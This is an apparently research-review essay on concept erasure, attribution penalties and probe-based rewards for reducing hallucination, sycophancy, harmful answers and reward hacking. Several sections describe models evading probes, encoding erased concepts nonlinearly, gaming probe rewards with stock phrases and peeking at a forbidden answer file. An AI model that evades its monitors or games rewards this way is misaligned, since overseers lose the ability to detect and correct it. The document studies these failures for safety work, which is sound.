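If removing one direction is not enough, a developer can remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this in *Null It Out* with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict gender, then remove from every representation the component along the classifier's weight vector, so the classifier gives every input the same score. They then train another classifier on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats chance.

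On word embeddings, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 percent. A small network with one layer of ReLU neurons still predicted gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same embeddings, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier does not show that others will fail.

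Those rounds turned out to be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the direction between the average male and average female embeddings gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed the embeddings of other words less. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explained why by proving that a linear classifier can do no better than one that ignores the activations if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

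One direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class mean. For any convex loss, such as those normally used to train classifiers, the average loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if every example sat at its class mean. If the class means coincide, the classifier would then receive the same input for every example, and it could do no better than give a constant answer.

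Their method, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the activation and μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this procedure removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes.

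### What equal means leave behind

Suppose a hidden value h is 1 or −1 for women and 3 or −3 for men, with each of the four values equally common. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE leaves h unchanged. A linear classifier that predicts 1 for men and 0 for women computes c + vh. Its average squared error, with the best choice of c, is

¼ + 5v²

which is lowest when v = 0, so training would teach it to ignore h. But h² is 1 for every woman and 9 for every man. The next layer of a network can separate them with just two neurons, because ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) is the absolute value of h, which is 1 for women and 3 for men. A linear classifier can read that perfectly. (The theorem is about average loss. A threshold set by hand at h = 2 would already classify three quarters of the applicants correctly.)

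Equal means over the whole dataset can also hide a difference within part of it. For example, a feature could be 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups were the same size, men and women would both average 0, but among nurses the feature would identify gender every time. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this and trained some of their classifiers within one profession at a time. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), researchers trained a representation to carry no demographic information overall. On one dataset, probes recovered the demographic attribute with an AUROC of at most 0.58 across the whole dataset, but up to 0.85 among people with the same task label. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

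This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap between women and men in how well a linear classifier recognised their professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap returned to 0.158, even though a linear classifier could predict gender from those representations no better than chance.

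### Reliance instead of expression

All of these methods act on expression, but what the résumé screener needs is a score that does not rely on gender. Suppose its representation has one coordinate k for skill and another, g, that is 1 for men and −1 for women, and its score is

s = w_k·k + w_g·g

Erasure replaces g with 0 for everyone. A developer can get the same scores by keeping g and setting its weight w_g to 0. The screener then still represents gender but no longer uses it.

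Fel and colleagues train for this with attribution penalties. Attribution methods estimate how much a part of the input or representation contributes to an output. Let v be the concept's direction, z the activations and ∇s the slope of the score with respect to them. Three of the seven attributions they use are

- Gradient: ν = ∇s·v
- Gradient × Input: ν = (∇s·v)(z·v)
- Shuffle: ν = the change in s when another example's value along v replaces this one's

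The penalty ω is the average of ν². For the linear screener, the Gradient and Gradient × Input penalties are both w_g², and the Shuffle penalty is 2w_g² if half the applicants are women. Fel and colleagues prove that in the linear case with fixed activations, all seven penalties are zero exactly when the score does not depend on the concept.

The choice of the direction v matters more than the choice of attribution. A probe's weight vector detects a concept well, but it may tilt away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, because this reduces the effect of noise. A penalty along the tilted direction leaves some of the network's reliance on the concept in place. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept avoids this tilt if everything else is balanced. In one comparison on fixed activations, accuracy on the hardest group of images was about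 90 percent with penalties along the difference of means and about 80 percent with penalties along a probe's direction.

### Waterbirds

The images in that comparison came from Waterbirds, a test in which a network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Fel and colleagues made the background a perfect predictor of bird type in training. All 2,066 training pictures showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a network could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test set showed each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

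The experiment used DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. This estimate used no bird labels, but it did supply information that the training pictures lacked. The experiment compared the penalties with INLP, LEACE and a plain projection that removes the background direction. Ordinary training of the whole network reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6 percent.

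| Where the method acts | Worst-group accuracy with penalties | Original background probe after penalties | Original background probe after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, pretrained network frozen | above 94% | as good as before | near chance |
| Last layer, whole network trained | 93–97.7% | near perfect or near chance, depending on the penalty | near chance |
| Block 9, whole network trained | 85.9–93.8% | AUROC 0.98–1.0 | near chance |

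With the pretrained network frozen, the three erasure methods were about as accurate as the penalties. The penalties did better at block 9, where Shuffle reached 93.8 percent and Gradient × Input 85.9 percent.

The original probe scored near chance for different reasons. After LEACE at block 9, its AUROC was 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe's was 0.59, but a nonlinear probe's was above 0.98. As in the example with h, the two backgrounds had equal means but different spreads, here along different directions. A quadratic reader, which can use squares and products of activations, can recover the background from that difference. LEACE's theoretical guarantee held at block 9, but the rest of the network still received the background, and two layers later ordinary linear probes could read it again.

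At the last layer, the most accurate penalties seem to have removed the background, because even a new nonlinear probe could not recover it. Gradient × Input allows this because it multiplies the readout's slope by z·v, so the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking z·v while the slope stays the same. In the two-weight network introduced earlier, with hidden value ax and output bax, the Gradient penalty is b² and the Gradient × Input penalty is a²b². Increasing a and decreasing b by the same factor lowers the Gradient penalty without changing the output. The Gradient × Input penalty falls only if the output depends less on x, which can happen by shrinking either a or b. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable can block the gradient through z·v, so that the penalty changes only the readout.

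The encoder could also satisfy the penalties without removing the concept. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalized direction v fixed during training, the encoder came to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty did not cover. When they instead recomputed v every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to about 95 percent.

### Erasing again and again

Updating an erasure in the same way can make things worse. Belrose and colleagues had left open whether gradient descent could "circumvent" linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network that was allowed to use only six of its seven inputs. The best possible accuracy was 79.2 percent with the seventh input and 60.8 percent without it. They trained the network normally, then erased the seventh input's direction partway through the network and continued training.

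When the erasure stayed fixed, the network encoded the input along another direction, and within 100 steps a new linear probe could read it perfectly. When the erasure was updated every 20 steps, the network slowly learned to encode the input nonlinearly. After 600 to 800 steps, the network's accuracy just after a fresh erasure was within one percentage point of the maximum, so it was using the unwanted input about as well as before. This happened in all five runs.

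The network encoded the unwanted input u roughly as its product with a permitted input c. If c is 1 or −1 equally often, the product uc has no linear correlation with u, so linear erasure does not remove it. A later layer that also receives c can multiply uc by c to recover u. When the researchers removed the nonlinear layers after the erasure, the network could not use this code, and accuracy fell to chance. Repeated erasure had hidden the network's reliance on u from linear probes without removing it, which is worse for the developer than a failure the probes could detect.

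### Whether the concept has to go

The résumé screener can still encode gender, provided it does not rely on it. Erasing gender is one way to prevent reliance, but it is more than the developer needs, and linear erasure does not guarantee that later nonlinear layers will not use gender. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on biased data with one trained on balanced data. The balanced classifier relied on the sensitive attribute much less and had much better worst-group accuracy, but the attribute was about equally readable in all of the classifiers. A probe would therefore have given a developer little reason to prefer the balanced one.

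The developer also needs the concept to stay readable for some checks on the screener. These include changing an applicant's gender along v to see whether the score stays the same, and looking for other groups that the screener treats differently.

Whether a representation still expresses the concept matters when other people receive it. A company that shares embeddings of its customers' messages cannot control what classifiers the recipients train, and a guarantee about its own readout doesn't cover those classifiers. The same applies within a company if another team later trains a new readout without the penalty. These cases require erasure that works against nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is intractable in general without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called it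 "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) has since given guarantees for representations that are independent of the concept and can reconstruct the original when combined with it, so the protection depends on how much independence training achieves.

A reliance penalty similarly depends on the direction v. Waterbirds has pairs of pictures that differ only in background, but real male and female applicants also differ on average in their jobs, hobbies and wording. A direction estimated from them therefore mixes gender with other things, some of which may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Editing only the gender in each résumé gives a cleaner direction, but a penalty along it may still let the screener rely on a hobby that mostly men list.

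Fel and colleagues tried a less tidy problem, detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In the training data, every patient with the condition also had a chest drain, which treats it. Ordinary training reached 33.3 percent worst-group accuracy, and training on balanced data reached 56.0 percent. Both the penalties and the erasure methods closed most of that gap when the researchers supplied drain labels. The researchers also had a language model pick out suspicious features from a sparse autoencoder, and penalties based on those features matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. They still used drain labels to choose the settings, however, and each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

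## Using a probe as a reward to reduce hallucination

The résumé screener had to stop using something its activations encoded. A language model that hallucinates, or confidently states something false, often has the reverse problem, because its activations can indicate that a claim is doubtful while its text presents the claim as fact. A person or a program with web search can check such claims, but reinforcement learning needs scores for millions of texts, and checking that many is too slow and expensive. A probe can score them with almost no extra computation. However, training may improve the probe's score without making the model more truthful, and this risk depends partly on how the score enters the gradient.

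### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a probe gives each text τ a penalty c(τ), which is higher the more likely the text seems to be false. If the model writes τ with probability π(τ), the expected penalty is

ω = Σ π(τ) · c(τ)

where the sum covers every text the model could write. The weights affect both factors, because the probe calculates c(τ) from the model's activations. The product rule therefore splits the gradient in two:

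∇ω = Σ ∇π(τ) · c(τ) + Σ π(τ) · ∇c(τ)

Since ∇π(τ) = π(τ) ∇log π(τ), each sum is an average over the texts the model writes, so a training program can estimate both from samples:

∇ω = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇c(τ)]

The first part is the policy gradient, and descending it makes heavily penalised texts less likely. The second part changes the activations so that the same text receives a lower penalty. Fel and colleagues derive a version in which every token has its own score.

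As an example, suppose a model answers a question with a false date 40 percent of the time and otherwise admits that it does not know. The probe gives the false date a penalty of 0.9 and the admission 0.1. Either part of the gradient can reduce the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.26:

| | Chance of the false date | Penalty for the false date | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 0.9 | 0.42 |
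| The model writes different text | 20% | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| The same text produces different activations | 40% | 0.5 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the model gives the false date as often as before, and the probe has become worse at detecting it.

A training program can remove the second part by detaching the score, which means treating c(τ) as a constant when calculating the gradient. But the program recalculates the score at each step from the model's current activations, which shift as the weights change, so the penalty for a given text can still drift. To prevent this, the program can run the text generated by the model in training through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Each text then keeps the same penalty throughout training, so the model can lower its expected penalty only by generating different text.

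The new text may be no better. If the probe penalizes some confident wording of the false date by only 0.05, the best policy in the example is to use that wording every time. Whether training finds this policy depends on how often the model produces such wording, because the policy gradient can reinforce only text the model has written.

### Comparing attached and detached scores

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models by passing gradients through a probe's score. They started with chat models that comply with harmful requests and penalised activations that the probe classified as harmful. When they kept the probe's weights fixed, training moved the models' activations across the probe's decision boundary, but the models remained harmful. The fixed probe was still applied to the changing model, not to a frozen copy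 of it. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the models became much less harmful. They rarely refused requests, but often reinterpreted them. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment and compared it with detached scores. Their detached versions used the difference between the mean activations on harmful and safe answers. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with harmfulness measured from 0 to 1 by a separate grader:

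| How the score entered training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Attached, with an updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Detached, reading the current model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Detached, reading a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Detaching the score largely preserved the original probe's performance, and also using a frozen copy made no visible difference. The rows also use different directions, but two further tests suggest that the gradient caused the difference in performance. Using the attached method's own probe as a detached reward kept its AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86. Adding an attached penalty to a method that had used only a frozen copy lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67. These tests had one run per setting. A newly trained linear probe could still detect harmfulness after attached training,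 so the model had changed how it encoded the concept without erasing it.

Longer training produced both kinds of alternative solution. With the attached score, activations grew until some tokens exceeded a size limit above which the training program ignored them. The measured loss could then be low because the penalty no longer applied to those tokens. With the frozen copy, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless.

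### Training a model to correct itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 training questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemma wrote four long answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, listed the checkable claims in every answer and checked each one twice using web search. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. Of almost 5 million claims, 65 percent were supported, 23 percent were unsupported and 12 percent were undecided.

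They trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements:

| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right thing | 0.88 |

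The first two probes find likely errors. When the classification probe gives a claim a score of at least 0.7, Gemma receives a separate prompt saying that a grader has flagged the claim. Gemma must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a short continuation that does so. The last two probes grade this continuation, and their scores are the main part of the reward.

Before training, Gemma maintained 39 percent of the claims that Gemini had found to be false, retracted 13 percent and tried to correct 48 percent. Among the corrections that Gemini graded, only 15 percent fixed the error without adding a new one, whereas 69 percent of the retractions were good. Retracting is easier because the model only has to identify the doubtful part, without supplying something true to replace it.

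The reward included several safeguards against the model exploiting the probes. Unreadable or badly formatted text earned −0.2, and vague text earned 0. Otherwise, a correction earned the probe's estimated probability that it was good, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions earned at most about two thirds as much, and maintaining a claim always earned 0, even if the claim was true. An adjustable penalty pushed the model towards 60 percent corrections and 40 percent retractions, and another discouraged it from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

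Training lasted 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, and that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000. Gemini then graded the model's responses to flagged claims in its answers to 999 new questions. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Training steps | False claims corrected | False claims properly retracted | True claims maintained |
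|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0.1% |

By step 60 the model had learned to retract, but its corrections had not improved. It later made more good corrections and fewer good retractions. At step 360 it handled just over half of the false claims well, about the same share as at step 60.

The last column shows an unintended result of the reward. Because the model was never rewarded for maintaining a claim, it learned to back down whenever the detector flagged one, without judging whether the detector was right. The damage was small only because the detector was usually right, flagging about ten false claims and one true one in each answer.

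### How much of the reduction came from training

Prasad and colleagues report a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations for a complete system. In this system, the detector checks the answer as the model writes, and the model inserts corrections and retractions before continuing. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 versions. The system selects the most common action among them, then uses the reward probe to pick the best version with that action.

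The researchers also tested smaller parts of the system. In the table below, remaining errors are those the model neither fixed nor properly retracted, plus true claims it wrongly changed or withdrew.

| System | Errors remaining per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with detector and inserted corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
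| Trained model with detector and inserted corrections | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing from 32 versions | 7.4 | 58% |

Someone who used the trained model without the detector would therefore see a 10 percent reduction in hallucination. The detector and inserted corrections reduce hallucination by 31 percent without any training, and adding training increases that reduction by about 26 percentage points.

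The 10 percent is interesting because the reward applied only to the responses to flagged claims, yet the model also began to make fewer false claims in its original answers. The study does not establish why. Learning to treat particular claims as doubtful may have made the model less likely to write them in the first place.

Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 points of the full system's 58-point reduction to changes in what the model writes after a correction, and 13 to the corrections and retractions themselves. An early correction can stop the model from building further claims on an error, and may also make it more careful in general. When the model inserts corrections, it also makes about four fewer claims per answer, with about six fewer false claims, so saying less may explain part of the gain.

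Inserted corrections can also do harm. In one answer about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly said it did not know of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found derailments like this in about 3 percent of answers.

### Checks for side effects

The trained model, used on its own, made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by claiming much less. In 50.9 percent of comparisons, Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

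The probes also still worked on the trained model's activations. The detector caught 62 percent of false claims in the original model's answers and 61 percent in the trained model's. To test the reward probes, the researchers used them to choose among 32 responses to each flagged claim. The chosen response handled a false claim well about 55 percent of the time, whether the probes read activations from the trained model or the frozen copy.

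Goodfire's blog post about the study, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment did not really compare the two, because the probe read a frozen copy of the model. Changing the representation could not improve the reward, so training put no direct pressure on it. The result does show that 360 steps of training on the text did not disturb the representation by accident. Testing the company's conclusion would require training the same model with a probe score that changes to its representation can affect.

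Gemini's judgements did not enter the reward directly, and in that sense they are a held-out measure. But Gemini also labelled the data for the probes, so a consistent mistake could affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such problems. Some of the corrections that Gemini accepted are also less informative than a reader might expect. In one case, the model had invented a traffic accident as an example of severe blood loss, and the correction replaced it with a general statement about internal bleeding and dehydration.

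### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried a similar reward in a Stanford University student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, and got the opposite result. Their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A program can check the answer exactly, so it is easy to see when a probe's score is wrong.

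The model was first trained with the checking program as the reward. A linear probe on its activations at the end of its reasoning then predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent.

Then they made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checking program's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. A second run started from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and also reached a probe score of 0.99. The accuracy of its first answers on new problems fell from 29 to 7 percent.

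The probe had learned to rely on style. In the data used to train it, correct answers more often contained phrases such as "let me" and "step by step". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such markers. At least three of them appeared in 15 percent of answers from the model trained with the checking program, and in every answer from the second run. The markers were no longer noticeably connected with correctness, but the probe still scored the answers highly.

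Detaching the score, so that no gradient passed through the probe, was not enough to prevent the failure in these runs. The researchers replaced the scoring model with the latest version of the trained model each round instead of keeping it frozen, so changes in the activations may have contributed. However, the change in writing style alone was very large.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's score prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 0.1. This fix requires a reliable check on every answer, which developers lack for hallucinations. The project tested probe rewards on only one task and one very small model, so it is evidence that this failure can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does.

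### Rewarding autoencoder features

A developer could also derive internal rewards from a sparse autoencoder by rewarding or penalising particular latents. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such latents. *SAEPO* (2026) uses them to assign credit to individual tokens during reinforcement learning.

A latent that separates good answers from bad ones may still be a poor proxy for good reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the activations from reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. Its latents separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 out of a maximum of 1, while an ordinary autoencoder trained without the rewards scored 0.01. But most of the difference was in the form of the text rather than the quality of the reasoning.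 The researchers did not use these latents as a reward, but a model trained on them could probably earn a good score by making its solutions look finished, much as Yeung and Ramaswamy's model did with its stock phrases.

Feature absorption can also cause a latent for false claims to stay off for one kind of false claim. A penalty on that latent would then leave those claims unpunished.

### Why honest correction may have been easier

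The probe with an AUROC of 0.98 failed as a reward, while probes with an AUROC of 0.88 worked. These numbers come from different tasks, but they show that a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to what happens when a model optimises the probe's score. It matters more whether the model can easily find texts that the probe wrongly scores highly.

Such texts may have been harder to find in the hallucination study. Good and bad corrections answered the same prompt and often began with the same words, such as "actually, let me check that", so the probes could probably rely less on style to distinguish them. Prasad and colleagues also trained the reward probes on more than 600,000 graded responses, including corrections that addressed the wrong error or introduced a new one. The probes used attention to combine activations from across the whole response. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for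 Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites an earlier study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but probes with this kind of attention mechanism resisted evasion.

The original model could also produce honest corrections without any further training. Using the reward probes to choose the best of 256 responses raised the share of false claims it handled well from 17 to 34 percent. Choosing by Gemma's own written ratings raised the share to only 22 percent, and in an earlier version of the project, training on those ratings made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations apparently contained a better signal of response quality than its written ratings did.

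Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run started from a model that already solved more than half of its problems, so the ability to give good answers is not enough by itself. The safeguards in Prasad and colleagues' reward, which ruled out vague or unreadable responses and limited retractions, may explain the different result. Prasad and colleagues did not test the system without these safeguards or without the frozen copy, so it is unclear which of them were necessary. They also acknowledge that further training might eventually favour evading the probe.

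Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, since its blog post advertises Silico, a platform for finding and changing unwanted behaviour in models. The supporting evidence from Fel and colleagues, including their later experiments on reward hacking and sycophancy, comes from the same company and some of the same researchers. The closest independent tests are not replications. Libon and colleagues made Qwen3-14B more honest by training it against deception probes, but they attached the score and kept updating the probes. They also measured whether the model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure, not whether its claims were true. Yeung and Ramaswamy's method, which is closer to the one in the hallucination study, failed.

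## Training against reward hacking and sycophancy through internal representations

A developer may want to use the same probe to discourage a behaviour in training and then to watch for it once people use the model. This works only if the model's behaviour improves and the probe still detects the concept correctly in the trained model. Fel and colleagues measured both in language models that were prone to agree with users too readily, read a prohibited file or comply with harmful requests.

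### Levels of monitoring

When a probe stops working, the activations may still encode the concept in a form that another probe can detect. Fel and colleagues therefore test a series of monitors, each of which changes more of the original probe:

- Level 1 reuses the original probe unchanged.
- Level 2 fits a new linear probe at the same layer.
- Level 3 fits a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
- Level 4 reads a different layer of the same model.
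- Level 5 uses a different model to read the input or output text.

A refitted probe is one fitted again on the trained model's activations. Refitting requires labelled examples, and the developer has to know that the old probe needs replacing. Low scores don't show that a probe has failed, because a well-behaved model would also produce them.

How often a model shows a behaviour and how well a probe detects that behaviour can change independently. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and text showing the unwanted behaviour produces the activations (1, 0) while other text produces (0, 0). A probe that reads the first coordinate separates them perfectly. If training changes the activations for the unwanted text to (0, 1), the old probe gives both kinds of text a score of 0, but a refitted probe that reads the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Neither probe's accuracy depends on how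 often the model writes the unwanted text, which could be as often as before or almost never.

A model that no longer misbehaves produces few examples for a probe to detect, so Fel and colleagues run a fixed set of texts through each trained model and probe the resulting activations. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out any new form of the behaviour that training may have created.

### Sycophancy learned from preference data

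Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In its basic form, it increases the margin

s = log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

where π is a reply's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the model before DPO.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) made the open model OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answer in one of eleven ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards.

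The training pairs contain no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4 percent are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 conversations, and none of those shows the model giving in to a false correction. The cause seems to be a difference between the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and the larger model is about 22 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. The signal appears to be spread thinly across the data, since removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had only a weak effect.

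Before DPO, Fel and colleagues estimated a sycophancy direction from the model's activations by comparing replies that gave in with replies that held firm. Steering the model along this direction moved its sycophancy rate anywhere from 90 percent to 0, so the direction affects its answers. They then added the Gradient × Input penalty from the Waterbirds experiment to DPO, with the margin s as the score. The penalty discourages the model from using the sycophancy direction to prefer the chosen replies, but not from preferring them for other reasons.

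With the best settings, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while average accuracy on six benchmarks matched that of ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter result is less certain, because ordinary DPO had increased that model's sycophancy less.

Filtering the data, penalising individual examples and adding instructions to the training prompts all did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything. Other reliance penalties also failed, including Shuffle, which had done best at the intermediate layer in Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need some visible trace of sycophancy in individual examples, while Gradient × Input changes the direction of the weight updates. They did not test this explanation, so it is hard to predict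 which penalty would work on another behaviour.

During one 7-billion-parameter run, the original direction's AUROC as a monitor fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe's stayed perfect. However, the test was easy because the replies came from five pairs of templates, such as "I stand corrected" and "I stand by my answer", and the refitted probe had trained on replies from the same templates. It could have separated the replies by recognising an apology, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch subtler agreement.

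### The Countdown task

In Countdown, the number puzzle from Yeung and Ramaswamy's project, the answer is an expression that equals a target. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a version whose prompt gives only a range containing the target. A second file contains the exact number, but the prompt forbids the model to read it. The model can also do well without opening the file, because the target is always the lowest number in the range. "Honest" solving here means any solving without opening the file, including answers that use this pattern.

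A correct answer on the nth attempt earns 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second. The researchers added a penalty based on a probe to this reward. They took the probe's highest score on any token in a run and compared it with the scores of the other 31 runs on the same problem. A run one standard deviation above the average lost up to 0.4, four times the 0.1 lost by needing a second attempt. They calculated the score from the model's own activations, with or without passing gradients through the score, or from the activations of a frozen reference model.

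The table shows the results after training, averaged over three runs. The researchers also tested the models on chess puzzles, where a forbidden file contained the best move, without training them on chess.

| Training on Countdown | Peeking in Countdown | Honest solving in Countdown | Peeking in chess | Honest solving in chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward alone | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
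| With a penalty from the model's own activations | almost none | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| With a penalty from a frozen model | almost none | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Within ten updates, training on the task reward alone made the model peek every time. A penalty along a random direction made no difference, so the effect depends on what the probe measures. Excluding runs with peeking from each update worked in only one of three trials, perhaps because this withholds the reward for peeking but adds no penalty.

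The training program could have detected peeking by recording which files the model opened, but the study did not compare the internal score with a penalty based on that record. It therefore shows that an internal score can prevent peeking, but not that it works better than a simple check. The frozen model's advantage in chess is also hard to interpret, because the paper identifies that model as Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model, when describing its method, but calls it the frozen base model in its results.

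All the penalties nearly eliminated peeking, but they affected the original probe differently. When gradients passed through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. With the other methods it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. A developer who checked only the model's behaviour would not have noticed that one penalty had ruined the original probe.

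The likely reason is the second part of the gradient described in the previous section, which lowers the penalty by changing the activations for the same text. Training can follow both parts at once, so the model stops peeking and the probe also stops being able to detect peeking.

### Harmful answers

The harmfulness experiment used the internal score as its only reward, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests.

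Researchers had removed Llama 3 8B's tendency to refuse, and its results follow the same pattern as Mistral's in the previous section. The harmful and safe requests in this table were not used to choose the settings. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the third column gives the results when the answer already began by complying.

| Training method | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after a compliant opening | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
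|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.87 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by a text grader | 0.52 | 0.42 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Imitating the least harmful of four answers | 0.69 | 0.61 | 84% | 0.87 |
| Updated probe with gradients through it | 0.30 | 0.26 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Fixed direction on a frozen copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

The main drawback of the frozen-copy reward was that the model refused more safe requests. The effect was larger with Mistral, where the share of safe requests answered fell from 91 to 67 percent.

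The comparison also somewhat favours the frozen-copy reward because it was tuned more than the other methods. Fel and colleagues searched over its strength, the number of answers per prompt and how it assigned credit to tokens. They searched only over strength for the updated probe and used a single setting for each text-based method. They ran each setting once. Still, the frozen-copy reward performed well at most of the strengths they tried, so careful tuning probably does not explain the whole difference.

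*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which introduced the updated-probe method, reports that a large share of the trained models' responses to harmful requests were disrupted text. But the change in behaviour was hard to undo. Removing the directions responsible for refusal raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the harmfulness of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07.

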